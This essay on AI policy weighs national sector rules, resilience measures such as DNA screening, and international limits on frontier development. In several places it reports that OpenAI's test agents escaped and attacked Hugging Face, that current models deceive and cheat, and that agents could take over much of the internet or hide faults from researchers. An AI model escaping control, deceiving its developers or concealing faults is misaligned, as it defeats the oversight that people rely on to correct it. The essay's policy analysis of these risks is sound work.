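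The argument for national rules depends on how much of the damage from lax rules falls at home, as some invented numbers show. Suppose lax rules earn a country 10 units of extra income a year and cause 30 units of damage. If all the damage falls at home, the country loses 20 overall, so it should tighten its rules whatever its neighbours do. If only a quarter falls at home, the country gains 10 and loses 7.5, while its neighbours lose 22.5. On these numbers, a country has no selfish reason to tighten its rules if less than a third of the damage falls at home.

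Careful countries might even win the economic competition. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should compete for the benefits that remain after subtracting the losses from AI accidents. Suppose a careless country gains 10 a year from AI and loses 6 to accidents, while a careful one starts two years later, gains 8 and loses 2. The careful country catches up six years after the careless one started, and stays ahead. But Jackson expects countries to suffer from other people's irresponsible use of AI, and thinks resilience will matter more as accidents spread more easily between connected systems.

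Nuclear power has had the same problem. In April 1986 the reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet government announced the accident, and Britain restricted sales of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. Governments kept their national regulators but within months agreed a treaty that obliges a country to warn others of an accident that may affect them. So nuclear safety is mostly left to national governments, except in the worst accidents, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

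### What the argument leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Their discussion of AI races concerns accidents, so it also excludes cyberattacks on foreign countries. These limits are reasonable for one essay, but they remove the cases in which most of the damage falls abroad. A government that tolerates criminal hackers who attack only foreigners suffers almost none of the damage. A government may also rush an unreliable weapon into service because it fears a rival's army more than an accident. The claim that countries have little reason to race therefore covers only civilian accidents, few of which could become catastrophes.

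Much of the case for national action on cyberattacks still holds, but for a different reason. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be at the targets of attacks. A government has a strong incentive to protect its own hospitals, whoever is attacking them, and doesn't need the attacker's government to cooperate.

This reasoning is weaker when a defence protects the whole world. A government gets nearly all the benefit of securing a city's water supply, but only a small share of the benefit of paying volunteers to repair Linux, because almost every country uses it. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay. The large backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software is what we would expect if most governments did so.

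Contagious disease is harder still, because a virus made in the country with the weakest controls can reach the country with the strongest. Better hospitals and faster vaccines would save many lives there but would not keep the virus out.

The military case is also unresolved. Medical and aviation regulators have no authority over another country's army, so restraint has to come from that army's own commanders or from agreements with its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a concern, but their argument gives no reason to think national rules would be enough.

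### One regulator for each kind of use

Narayanan and Kapoor want the bodies that already supervise an activity to supervise AI within it. Their best example is self-driving cars in the United States, where federal, state and local authorities shared supervision, set standards and collected evidence. Companies knew they could lose their licences, as Cruise did. Aviation regulators held AI to existing safety standards rather than lowering them to speed up adoption.

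Social media went badly. TikTok's success with automated recommendations pushed its competitors to rely on them more heavily, and regulators were slow to act. Road and air transport had more than a century to develop standards, and in the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

Harm from some uses of AI will be hard to trace, as it is with social media. If an AI system misreads a scan, the hospital can compare the scan with what the doctors later found. But if a chatbot slightly worsens the judgement of millions of people, there may be no single case that anyone can take to a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to collect evidence early.

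They also warn against rules that treat a whole sector as equally dangerous. An insurer might use AI to decide claims and to read scanned forms, but only the first use could ruin a customer. Good rules can even speed up adoption. After the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

Companies seem to need the supervision. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five firms had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. These firms were already using AI, so the result is some evidence against the prediction in the 2025 essay that market forces would largely control how companies use AI.

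Aviation is an awkward example for people who want to regulate use more than development, because the FAA must approve a new aeroplane before it flies. Other rules then cover pilots, maintenance and landing. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes both sets of rules and treats them as a model for regulating the development, deployment and use of AI together.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an aeroplane has one purpose, whereas nobody can list all the purposes of a language model, so the closest equivalent of FAA approval would be a check on an autopilot that contains a model. This argument seems right for most uses but is less convincing for hacking, where the model can do nearly all of the dangerous work with little additional software.

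Sector regulators would also have had no authority over the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped, because OpenAI was not treating patients, moving money or flying aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on use, but they make an exception for transparency, which they think developers should have to provide. If developers had a duty to report, the government would have learned of the attack, though probably only after it had happened.

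### What resilience consists of

Some resilience measures are very specific, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins before shipping it, and can check who the customer is. These checks would obstruct an attacker whether or not AI had helped with the plan.

The United States adopted a stricter version of this on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't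 authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

But the policy applies only to people and organisations that take federal research money. An attacker with private funds can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and responsible suppliers have to compete on price with those that don't screen. Both houses of Congress have bills on the subject, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into a law that covers every supplier.

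In a 2026 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose using AI to "red-team" computer systems, which means having friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Technology companies already do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor want it extended to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. They also want people to be rewarded for reporting flaws in products beyond those of technology companies. In biology, trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help so that governments could find the gaps in their controls.

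Early warning depends on information that governments mostly lack. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports, so it contains only failures that journalists covered. Compulsory reporting would add failures that never made the news, including near misses, which are the most useful cases if small failures do precede large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also want legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, who may know about failures that a company does not want to report.

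Narayanan and Kapoor call most of these measures "no regret" policies because the measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Open-weight releases are an exception. They put AI in the hands of more defenders, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

### Who has paid for it

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor called governments' record on resilience "underwhelming" and blamed the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress must pass laws and provide money, agencies must work together, and thousands of local organisations must act on what they learn. American government has also accumulated many points where someone can block a decision. But a president can restrict a few AI companies with a signature, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that created the risk.

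Britain has since made the clearest commitment. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government will spend £165 million on biosecurity, an extra £120 million on AISI, £70 million on a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in vital systems, and £60 million on AI for cyber defence, a total of £415 million. Some of the biosecurity money will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the laboratory's budget as up to £300 million, but up to £200 million of that is free use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

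The United States had been moving in the opposite direction. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps operators of power grids, water systems and other vital services defend themselves. Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reported that nearly 1,000 of its staff, about a third, have left or lost their jobs since President Trump took office. Its acting director planned to hire 300. McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reported that the agency had also reduced its help to those operators. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*.

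The attack on Hugging Face seems to have changed some minds. *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (Raw Story, 2026) relays a report that congressional Republicans, who had voted for cuts to CISA, were trying to restore its money and staff. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January want to rebuild the agency too. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that they also plan to extend a grant programme for state and local cyber defence and give more help to water companies. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats is due to expire on 11 December.

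AI companies have also offered help with defence. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion of subsidised access to its cyber-defence models, training and technical help for people who protect essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that American operators would come first. OpenAI's earlier *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model for defence against disease.

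OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is larger than the proposed cut to CISA, but the two aren't equivalent. Part of the pledge is a discount on OpenAI's own products, which does little for industrial operators who lack the staff to install repairs. A company can also end a programme whenever it likes. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described resilience as "the most neglected component today" among defences against AI's risks.

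### When step-by-step rules are enough

If organisations adopt AI slowly, regulators can watch the first users, correct mistakes and revise the rules before most people are exposed. In one small example, journalists found that New York City's chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The damage was mostly limited to the city, which could correct the chatbot or switch it off.

This approach needs harm that is local, visible and reversible. The examples below have these features to very different degrees.

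| Failure | Is the harm local? | Would anyone notice early? | Can people undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty diagnostic tool in a hospital | Yes | Yes, if the hospital checks results | Not for patients already harmed, but the hospital can stop using it |
| Unsafe self-driving car | Yes | Yes, after a crash | The same, because a regulator can withdraw the licence |
| Harmful recommendation algorithm | Partly | Often not | Slowly |
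| Attack through widely used software | No | Sometimes only after a break-in | Partly, since stolen data stays stolen |
| Contagious virus made from unscreened DNA | No | Probably only once people fall ill | No |
| Agents that escape a developer's test | Not necessarily | Only if someone is monitoring them | It depends how far they get |

The case for gradual national rules is strong for the first two rows and reasonable for the third. It is weakest for the virus, because the first failure might be the catastrophe. Most AI uses that people encounter in a normal week probably resemble the first three rows, so sector regulators still have much to do.

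Even sensible measures can take too long. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after the deadline set by a presidential order, and the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, about 26 months after the deadline. Open-weight models trail the best ones by only about seven months. The delay may have done little harm so far, since the mid-2025 laboratory trial found that AI did not help novices much. But DNA screening was an old and popular idea that major American suppliers supported, and a new or unpopular rule would probably take longer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation moves too slowly even if adoption never speeds up.

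Their view still requires some international cooperation. The 2025 essay lists it among the "no regret" measures, partly because a government locked in a conflict with another great power might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when the United States and China were mainly competing to build better models. They don't specify what form the cooperation should take. One modest form could be a duty to warn other countries about an AI incident that could reach them, modeled on the treaty that followed Chernobyl. Each country would remain free to write its own rules.

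Trade might spread some rules without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own DNA screening, and that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. This could happen much faster than a negotiation among dozens of governments. However, a supplier with no American customers would not have this incentive, and an attacker could order from it.

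## The case for limits on AI development, national and international

If a system can be dangerous while only its developer has it, like the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, some authority must supervise the developer. That supervision must start before release and cover models the company never sells. A country can do this alone for companies on its own territory. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so even one state legislature can regulate a large share of frontier AI development.

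### Laws that already bind developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that few have reached. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can count operations before anyone knows what a model can do. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other risks, the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must regularly send the state summaries of how they assess that risk. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework but can't stop a training run.

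SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most of the categories require harm to people. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, which helps explain why, according to Fortune, no existing policy required anyone to disclose it.

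New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators revised the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of the 15 days California allows. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

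Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. But these duties mainly concern models that a company places on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing before then.

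| Law | What triggers it | Does it reach models used only internally? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, but only through risk assessments and reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Through audits, as far as a company's safety framework covers internal use |
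| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Mostly not |

The European rules cover smaller models than the American rules do, but they cover less of the period before release, which is when the agents at OpenAI escaped.

Even the legislators who sponsored the three state laws think more is needed. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked AI companies to negotiate a shared limit on how fast they develop the technology, one that outsiders could verify. They expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

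### Stricter national limits

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models like aeroplanes. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a model's release. That power would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved.

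By September, Amodei wanted controls inside the companies too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, as some banking supervisors have. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to unchecked progress, which he said would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Competition law, for example, generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

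The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer.

A fixed wait matters more as AI gets faster at research. Suppose a company takes four months to produce each generation of models. A 14-day wait lengthens that by 12 percent and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. If AI later cuts the work to a week, the company could produce 52 generations a year with no wait, about 17 with the 14-day wait and fewer than four with the 90-day wait. The wait would then create the kind of bottleneck that some economists expect to appear even without a law. A company could weaken the rule by improving one model continuously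 and never calling it new, so the law would need to define a new model carefully, and somebody inside the company would need to check.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Critics doubt that a company should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure causes a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals when everyone slows down, so its support for a limit is weak evidence that the limit is strict enough.

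The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

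Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That is a serious problem for any ban on precursors, because customers pay for the same abilities that worry people most, such as skilled programming and long unsupervised work. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would leave most existing products alone.

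### Why one country's limit might not be enough

Strict national rules can't keep out a contagious virus or a self-spreading cyberattack, and an American law doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

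Many people at the AI companies share this worry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts said that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

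Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous AI is to the people who build it. Suppose two countries each choose between pacing and racing, with these invented payoffs. The last two rows assume that if either country races, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose control of AI and get nothing.

| One country's choice | Its payoff if the other paces | Its payoff if the other races |
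| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace, if racing is safe | 6 | 2 |
| Race, if racing is safe | 10 | 4 |
| Pace, if racing is dangerous | 6 | 1 |
| Race, if racing is dangerous | 5 | 2 |

If racing to develop AI is safe, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement to slow down needs penalties to hold. If racing is dangerous, a country that expects the other to slow down does better by slowing down too. It races only if it expects the other to race, so inspections that reassure both sides might be enough to make an agreement hold.

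Governments that disagree about misalignment will therefore disagree about what kind of agreement they need. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will see a limit as a concession to a rival. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. If he is right, stopping development would be in a country's own interest, even without considering other countries.

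### AI 2040 and the proposed treaty

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a deal. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls the scenario Plan A because they recommend it, but they don't predict that it will happen.

The deal would ban an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but would allow steady progress. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Their rivals would therefore catch up. Kokotajlo wants this because he fears that a few executives or one president could control the best AI. He would rather AI companies automated other people's jobs before their own. This brings him closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, since he thinks capability becomes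 more dangerous when it gets far ahead of public use.

Development would pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts, and resume only once researchers knew how to align something more capable. Life would still change very quickly. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent in a single year in the early 2030s, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037.

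Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Kokotajlo's team thinks this is feasible because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. They estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Even so, they give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it did.

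Scher and colleagues want a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The limit is one hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, would exceed it. They set it this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, a run of 10^24 operations four years from now would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10^25 today. They would therefore also ban some research into algorithms.

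The coalition would track AI chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. The limit is so low because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold but about two years to reach the prohibited one. Someone could still cheat by linking many small clusters, but that would be slower and easier to notice.

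The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They think racing would be worse, but they say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The general idea has some public support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.

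### How many states would have to agree

The number of states an agreement needs depends on what it limits. If it covers only the largest training runs, two might be enough to begin with. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that, of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, the United States had about 75 percent and China about 15 percent. The paper's data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

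A few other states control essential parts of the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that Taiwan's factories depend on, and Japan also has an important role. An agreement among these three governments and those of the United States and China could cover nearly all new frontier computing power for now. Scher and colleagues think a deal between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

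Extending the agreement to smaller and older systems would require many more states to join, because thousands of organisations can buy enough chips to adapt an open-weight model. The agreement would also do nothing about models people have already downloaded. Limits on frontier development are better suited to preventing loss of control over a new system than to stopping criminals from using an old one.

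### Where the talks stand

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American announcement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explained. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

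None of this limits development. It is closer to the modest duty to warn that followed Chernobyl than to arms control. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

China may not be racing to build artificial general intelligence. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim instead to use AI throughout the economy. A government with that aim would give up less by agreeing to limit frontier AI, but it may also see less reason to put political effort into a treaty. Informal contacts began before official ones, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with Brookings since October 2019.

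Talks at the United Nations include more countries but have even less force. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Associated Press reported that the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. Neither body can bind a government, and both cover only non-military AI.

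These talks are very far from Plan A. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If a deal instead preserved a large American lead, China would regard it as containment. Amodei's proposals have the same problem, since he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Monitoring can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but the two sides would still have to agree on how much of a lead each should have.

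### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of international limits often cite nuclear arms control. Kapoor and Narayanan object in their 2026 Knight Institute essay that even nuclear arms control required a treaty, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, whose basic methods are widely known.

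Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, consider whether controlling chips could limit AI development. One company, TSMC, dominates the production of advanced chips and depends on machines from another, ASML. But smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes the country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI grows gradually with its quality. They prefer bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel.

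These arguments are convincing against any attempt to keep existing capabilities from spreading. They are weaker against limits on the next generation of models, because a developer at the frontier needs many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in places that are hard to hide. Kokotajlo's team expects that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. Uranium controls didn't work perfectly either, but there are nine nuclear powers today, and President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. An imperfect limit on AI could also be worth having.

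Because the value of AI increases gradually, a state that cheats slightly on a training limit gains only a slight advantage, so cheating is less tempting than it is with nuclear weapons. But it is also harder to say when a violation has become serious, and negotiators would have to keep revising the threshold as algorithms improved. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments didn't have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years.

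Their other main objection is that controls can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. That figure measures how quickly followers reach a point that a leader has already passed, and is weaker evidence of how fast they would move with nobody to follow. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If so, a Chinese company that caught up in the six months Scher and colleagues allow would not then pull ahead as quickly. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Nobody has tested whether Chinese progress depends this much on American progress, and Chinese companies do plenty of original research, so it would be unwise to rely on that dependence for long.

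### Encryption, bomb-making instructions and concentrated power

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite past American attempts to restrict information. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon under export rules, proposed mandatory "backdoors" so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

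In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. That draft could have punished chemistry teachers along with terrorists. The version that Congress passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Both cases are good precedents against banning open-weight models. Such models are easy to copy and have many legitimate uses, and a ban would mostly burden people who meant no harm. But a rule for the handful of companies that can afford a frontier training run is much less intrusive than one for everybody who shares a file, and a training run can't be copied and passed around as code can. A capable agent can also carry out an attack itself, which neither a bomb recipe nor an encryption program could do.

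The two kinds of rule may be hard to keep separate. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance whether they would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release or limit where researchers may travel. Without such answers, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for control to grow with each new capability. Scher and colleagues answer clearly, but their answer partly confirms this fear because their proposed treaty would restrict research as well as training.

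Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention extraordinary if it acts before harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. A speed limit that Congress passed after public debate would act before harm and perhaps burden people who aren't responsible for it. The US government's actions in the summer of 2026 also bypassed normal lawmaking. According to Nolan, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few rules and little transparency. A detailed law might restrain a government that can already do this on its own authority.

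Amodei wants any legal power to block models to cover only his four dangers and to include protection against political favouritism. Concentrated power also worries people on the other side of the argument. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence, unlike a nuclear arsenal, could help a president end democracy at home. But refusing to regulate may leave the same power with a few companies. Plan A would address this by publishing research and keeping competing developers in several countries, which seems safer than a single global authority but makes it harder to stop dangerous methods from spreading.

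### What the extra time would be worth

A strategy that relies on limits alone has no backup if they fail. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the limits, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences. A political failure could be just as bad. Chip factories would keep running during a pause, so if the world's AI computing power tripled every year, a deal that collapsed after four years would restart the race with 81 times as much. Plan A therefore requires countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. Governments seem unlikely to comply, because that is when they would distrust their rivals most.

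Those who want to slow down must also explain how they would use the time. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, because current models deceive, cheat and attack in ways that researchers can study. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions better security for biological laboratories as another use.

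Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and Horowitz and Kahn also say that export controls provide a window of time, but they question whether anyone will use it. At the rate open-source maintainers were repairing the flaws Anthropic found in 2026, they would repair about 600 of the more than 4,400 that remained during a six-month delay, and clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Paying for more maintainers would make each month of delay more useful.

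Kokotajlo expects alignment research to take more than a year and isn't sure a decade would be enough, partly because a capable system could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. If that is right, Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay are far too short to solve alignment, though they might give its staff time to notice a particular fault.
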